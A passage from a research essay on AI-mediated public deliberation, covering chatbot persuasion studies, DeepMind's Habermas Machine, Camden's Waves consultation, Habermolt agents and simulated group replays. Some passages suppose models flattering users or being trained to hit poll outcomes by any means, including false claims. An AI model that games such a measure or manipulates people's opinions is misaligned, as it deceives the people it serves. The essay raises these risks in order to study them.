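| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread is small and somewhat uncertain. It was significant when people's answers before and after the conversation were compared, but not relative to the control group's change (p = 0.07), so part of it may come from answering the same questions twice. It is safer to conclude that the conversations did not reduce differences the way the polls had, though that comparison is between separate studies with different participants, held years apart.

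Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do. They have not confirmed this, and *The AI's Poker Face* counts somewhat against it, since flattery in that study affected how people felt about a conversation but not how much their opinions changed. The absence of opponents might also matter because people talking to a chatbot don't have to face anyone it describes. A Republican in Dallas, by contrast, could hear about deportation from someone with an undocumented relative, since several participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

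Users found DeepSeek's answers accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. Yet all six models had much the same effect on opinions. Only one of the 12 topics showed a significant difference between models, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. A conversation that people found unimpressive could therefore still have influenced them. Because the models' effects were so similar, using several of them may not cancel out one model's slant, at least with these models from 2025.

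### Why a shared direction is not a shared process

Hewitt and colleagues regard the match with the polls as some evidence that the models' influence is desirable, but they warn that models may change beliefs in very different ways. Comparing averages can't reveal these differences. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. A Deliberative Poll would move them to 4, 5, 7 and 8, and talking to a chatbot would move them to 2, 5, 8 and 9. The average rises to 6 either way, but the person most opposed moves furthest in the poll and not at all with the chatbot, which makes the supporters more enthusiastic.

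Deliberative Polls and AI-mediated deliberation can also move opinion in the same direction because both draw on expert writing. Experts write the briefings for Deliberative Polls, and language models learn from large amounts of text that includes expert writing. If educated opinion favours a proposal, both processes might move people towards it, whether or not the case for it is good. Matching results would then show that the models' output reflects the views of the people who prepare briefings.

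For the same reason, Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to reproduce the polls' results. A model could learn which way opinion had moved on each proposal and push people in that direction by any means that worked, including false claims. It would then score well without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. A model that gave people better information than the briefings had might score badly, because people would reach different conclusions from the poll participants.

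The benchmark would be better evidence about reflection if it compared what people had learned as well as the views they reached. Researchers could ask chatbot users and poll participants the same factual questions, then ask each person for the best argument against their own view. Suppose people in both groups turned against the bonds for newborns. The poll participants in Dallas might be able to explain what the bonds would cost and how supporters would reply, while the chatbot users might remember only that the idea had sounded expensive.

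## From an hour online to reflection at scale

In the Habermas Machine experiments, a paid volunteer spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Anyone who wants to align AI with reflected values needs evidence about how a society would spend years working out what advanced AI should value, perhaps with no chance to reverse the answer. The experiments are good evidence about that process only if the differences between the two cases don't matter.

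### What the experiments left out

All 5,734 participants lived in the UK, and most came from an online research platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on scaling up deliberation with AI, calls the whole sample representative, but only the 200 members of the virtual assembly were. The paper also describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run process may therefore attract people who are friendlier to AI than the public as a whole, and before-and-after comparisons leave out those who stay away. Researchers could narrow this gap by repeating the experiments in other countries and paying reluctant people more to take part.

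DeepMind tested no group larger than five, and even then the model had to leave out much of what people wrote. Five opinions of average length are together 2.6 times as long as an average group statement. A newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, but together they would be more than 500 times as long as the statement. An experiment could easily test whether people still recognize their views in a text that compresses them so much.

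The topics were also relatively easy, because people had heard arguments about most of them for years and the researchers had screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. The results are therefore weak evidence about discussions in which members find one another's views shameful. Some questions about AI could provoke that reaction, such as whether it should ever override a person's wishes for their own good. Moral graph elicitation and Collective Constitutional AI covered questions about AI, but mainly about how a chatbot should answer its users. Future studies could use harder questions and give people days to think about them, though researchers would have to accept some risk of upsetting participants.

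Two other gaps are the lack of any later follow-up and the use of models from 2023. Each would be easy to close on its own, but closing both at once is harder, because a study that follows people for three years will probably describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Low stakes are harder to fix. Nothing depended on what a group agreed, and only the human mediators could earn a bonus for a popular statement. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, lie or organize with others. Tessler and colleagues say that using the system well requires good faith. An experiment could pay one member of each group to pull the statement towards a fixed position and measure how far it moves. That would expose some weaknesses, but it could not reproduce the efforts of a company or government that expected to gain or lose power from the result.

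Longer and larger experiments can reduce the extrapolation needed to predict how a whole society would reflect with AI, but they cannot eliminate it. A society reflects on such a question only once, so there is no control group of people thinking it through without AI. Over the years, developers would replace the mediator, possibly with one trained on what people had concluded earlier, and living with AI would itself change what people value. Nor would anyone have a known correct answer against which to check the final result.

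### The case for generalizing

The best reason to expect the findings to hold elsewhere is that they held under several changes within the study. The main results also appeared in the representative assembly, and reweighting the convenience samples to correct for demographic imbalance made little difference. The group agreement index rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points in the three main cohorts, which is consistent given the margins of error.

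The researchers also tested the system on unfamiliar topics. They sorted their questions into 105 clusters by meaning and kept 12 topics out of the model's fine-tuning. The system still worked on those topics, so it had learned more than what people like to read about the subjects in its training data. Tessler and colleagues say they have no reason to think the results are specific to the UK.

These results are good evidence that a similar hour online would produce similar ratings in countries such as Ireland or Canada. However, every cohort followed much the same procedure, in small groups, with models from the same family. The held-out topics were new to the fine-tuned model but were still vetted questions about British public policy. Similarly, a drug trial that gives people of every age a single dose provides no evidence about taking the drug for ten years. The results that generalized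 were also about endorsement and convergence, which can occur without reflection.

### A field trial in Camden

A real consultation can test some of what was missing from the laboratory experiments. Demos, a British think tank, developed a method called Waves to help local councils involve more people at lower cost. The London borough of Camden was the first to try it, in a consultation on the future of adult social care. At the launch, Camden Council (2025) promised to use "the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions. More than 1,500 took part, in four phases from September 2025 to March 2026.

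| Phase | Participants | What they did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 residents, for 11 minutes on average | Wrote what would matter most if they needed care, and voted on others' answers | Predicted how people would vote on answers they had not seen |
| 2 | 41 residents, in three sessions | Heard experts, ranked ten priorities and proposed actions | Ran audio discussions and votes; answered questions from a library of trusted documents |
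| 3 | 564 residents, for about 10 minutes | Commented on a summary of the results so far | Collected the comments |
| 4 | 30 of the 41, in three sessions | Agreed what to expect of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government | Hosted video calls and polls |

The project's process report, Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), reports that the more ambitious software contributed little. The council did not use the predicted votes, because the supplier had not resolved its technical queries. Hardly anyone consulted the AI tool that answered questions. The discussion platform was supposed to run small groups without a facilitator, but it still needed some human help, and the council had to check its AI analysis by hand. By the last phase, the panel was using only Zoom.

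The platform also struggled to handle the number of proposals. Residents had proposed 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71. To get through that many, the platform cut each discussion to ten minutes, showed each person only some of the ideas, and eliminated the least popular after every round. According to the project's impact report, Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the top-ranked idea was for the council to bring more care in-house, but the council treats the ranking as an early step because people had so little time to deliberate.

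Demos staff listened in on some of the groups without facilitators. One of them recalls in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that some groups sat in silence at first but got better at running the discussion themselves. Between 83 and 93 percent of participants agreed afterwards that they had had opportunities to share their views, yet one noticed two people who hardly spoke and seemed nervous.

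The final expectations won between 83 and 97 percent support, above the 73 percent the panel had set as the threshold for consensus. In the closing survey, 93 percent thought the outcomes fairly reflected the discussion, and 83 percent felt that their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. If all 30 panellists answered, that 83 percent is 25 people. Eleven others had dropped out since the second phase, mostly because their circumstances had changed. If none of their views had changed a lot, the share would fall to 61 percent of the original 41.

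These are still self-reports, and the published results include no control group or comparison of people's positions before and after. The council already did most of what residents proposed, which is some evidence that the residents lacked basic information at the time, even though experts had briefed them. Presenters later challenged some of the ideas, which is an advantage of a process that lasts months.

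The trial had more at stake than an experiment, but its consequences so far are modest. The paper that went to the council's cabinet in July 2026, also called *We Care*, asked councillors to note the residents' expectations and support a plan for publicizing them, but sought no formal decision on the findings. The council intends to use the findings in its next social care strategy, due for approval in 2027, and to submit them to a national commission on social care. The council still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person. The Camden trial is therefore better evidence that residents will spend hours learning about a difficult subject than that AI mediation helps them do it.

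### Consultations that use models to sort comments

Most governments that use AI in consultations give it more modest tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) announces a study by the German foundation and the OECD, covering 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were making sense of large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions through virtual assistants, and translation. The first is aggregation, and the other two might help people reflect but do not ensure it.

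Canada's October 2025 consultation on its AI strategy is close in subject to the question of what AI should value. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* describes how the innovation ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort more than 64,000 responses from over 11,000 submissions into themes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and the ministry claims a success rate of at least 90 percent. At exactly 90 percent, the models would have misplaced about 6,400 responses. These errors are unlikely to be random, since models tend to represent unusual opinions less well.

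The ministry did not explain how it defined success or give the number of people behind each conclusion. According to its summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, which could mean that a large majority did or only a vocal few. The government wanted the results to inform its strategy, but BetaKit points out that they repeat much of what the minister and prime minister had already advocated. Without counts, outsiders can't tell whether the public agreed with the government or the summary overrepresented the comments that agreed with it.

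In Cambridge in 2024, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse planning comments, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry's digital team, describes a £45,000 follow-up with five more English planning authorities to test whether a tool piloted in Greater Cambridge would be as fast and accurate elsewhere. Officers could use the time saved to read comments more closely and talk to residents, but the planned test is not designed to measure whether residents think differently about their area.

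### Sending an AI representative

Camden's panel needed months of attention from its members. On Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate for absent users, a person may not know that a discussion is taking place. Each agent keeps a written memory of what its user has told it in interviews. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows enough to take part. By May 2026, the platform had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

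Opinions that agents write from memory vary less than those that follow an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.745 among opinions from memory and 0.649 among those that followed an interview, where 1 means that a text encoder represents two texts as vectors pointing in the same direction. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software scored 0.747, so the similarity is probably not specific to one model. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who agree to be interviewed may have more distinctive views.

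Users can correct anything their agent does, and each week the platform emails them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions. The user has to find and edit the old ones individually, so a more active agent can leave more mistakes to fix.

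Habermolt is closer to coherent extrapolated volition than the three main systems, because an AI predicts what people would contribute to a deliberation. But the users hear no objections and learn no new facts unless they later read the results. Low and colleagues call it an open question whether such a process can change the people it represents. Researchers can't yet use the platform to answer it, because the platform doesn't distinguish users who correct the agent's mistake from users who have changed their minds.

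Earlier work that Low and colleagues discuss defines a faithful representative as one that brings a group to the outcome its human would have reached in person. By that standard, a representative can give opinions that sound right and still fail, if agents treat one another's arguments differently than people would. Testing this requires running the same discussion twice, once with people and once with models.

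### Replaying 100 human groups

Shao (2026) made such a comparison in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. The human discussions came from a public collection of 500 online chats about the Wason card task. Players see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, for example that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is any vowel and any odd number, but many people start with a wrong answer.

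Shao used 400 groups to calibrate the simulation and held back 100 to test it. Each person in those 100 groups got an AI counterpart, which started from that person's answer before the discussion and saw neither the solution nor the human chat. The agents then discussed the puzzle among themselves. Shao ran the simulation with one DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat and reasoning modes, and repeated it with different instructions and random seeds, for 1,800 planned runs. Shao scored people and agents with the same code.

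| | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus, in the 45 groups where every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Consensus on the right answer, all 100 groups | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Consensus on a wrong answer, all 100 groups | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |

The first row is the fairest comparison. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while agents almost always did. The usual scoring keeps a silent member's last recorded choice, which can prevent a group from counting as unanimous. Depending on how silent members are scored, between 24 and 57 percent of the human groups reached consensus, compared with more than 57 percent of the model groups.

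To test whether the reasoning mode agreed so often because it worked out the answer, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" while keeping the logic the same. The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but 74.0 percent of them now agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7 percent on the right one, so their unanimity was not a reliable sign of good collective thinking.

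In another run, the agents could not see one another's messages. Consensus in the chat mode fell from 87 to 31 percent, so those agents had mostly converged through discussion. In the reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 percent, because most of the agents reached the same answer separately. Agreement among reasoning agents may therefore look like the result of persuasion when it is closer to one model answering several times.

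The study covers a logic puzzle. Shao chose the comparison of 45 groups after seeing the results, though an alternative scoring of 98 groups gave almost the same gaps. The agents on Habermolt rank statements rather than argue in a chat, so these rates can't be applied to them directly. In a much smaller replay, of 20 people in five groups discussing the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, the agents erred in the opposite direction, keeping closer to their starting opinions than the people had. Five groups are too few to establish much, but if the direction of the error depends on the question, subtracting a fixed amount of agreement wouldn't correct simulated deliberations.

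### How a small slant adds up

Long procedures raise a further problem, even if living people do all the deliberating. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that an AI mediator moves people's average position by 0.05 points per round on a seven-point scale, always in the same direction.

One session would almost certainly miss this slant. In DeepMind's virtual assembly, the standard error for the average shift on a question was about 0.13 points, more than twice the size of the slant. An assembly of that size would produce a statistically significant shift about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if there were no slant. The researchers would have needed roughly 10,600 people instead of 200 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, if precision improves with the square root of the sample size. The assembly's bias tests would not have helped, since they could miss a slant common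 to all groups.

After 20 rounds without correction, the slant adds up to a full point, enough to move the average person from "neutral" to "somewhat agree". But people may recover between rounds as they forget the statement, talk to friends or notice a mistake. If they lose a share c of the accumulated drift before each new round, the drift after n rounds is

drift = 0.05 × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ) / c

| Share recovered between rounds | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
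|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 10 percent recovery, the drift would level off at 0.5 points, and with 50 percent it would never exceed 0.1. The long-run result therefore depends heavily on how much people recover. A single session provides no information about recovery, because all three rows are identical after one round.

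Even if one session of an assembly like DeepMind's found no shift, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.25 points. A slant of 0.25 points, repeated 20 times without correction, would add up to 5 points on a scale with a 6-point range. Real drift would slow as people approached the end of the scale, and it might partly cancel out if developers kept replacing the model. For example, if a 0.05-point slant took a random direction in each round, the typical drift after 20 rounds would be about 0.22 points.

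Participants would probably recover from some of the slant, since most of the opinion changes after America in One Room had faded within ten months. But a process that relied on forgetting to limit slant would also lose much of what people had learned. And forgetting would leave the written statement unchanged, so the slant would persist if each round started from the last round's statement or if developers trained the next model on it.

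A longer experiment could measure the drift directly. Researchers could randomly assign 200 people to mediators built on two different models and hold 20 weekly rounds on the same questions. If only one model had the slant of 0.05 points per round, and participants didn't drift back between rounds, the two groups' average ratings would end up one point apart. That gap would be nearly four standard errors if the ratings were as noisy as the assembly's, so the study would probably detect it within five months. A third group with human mediators could help reveal a slant that both models shared.
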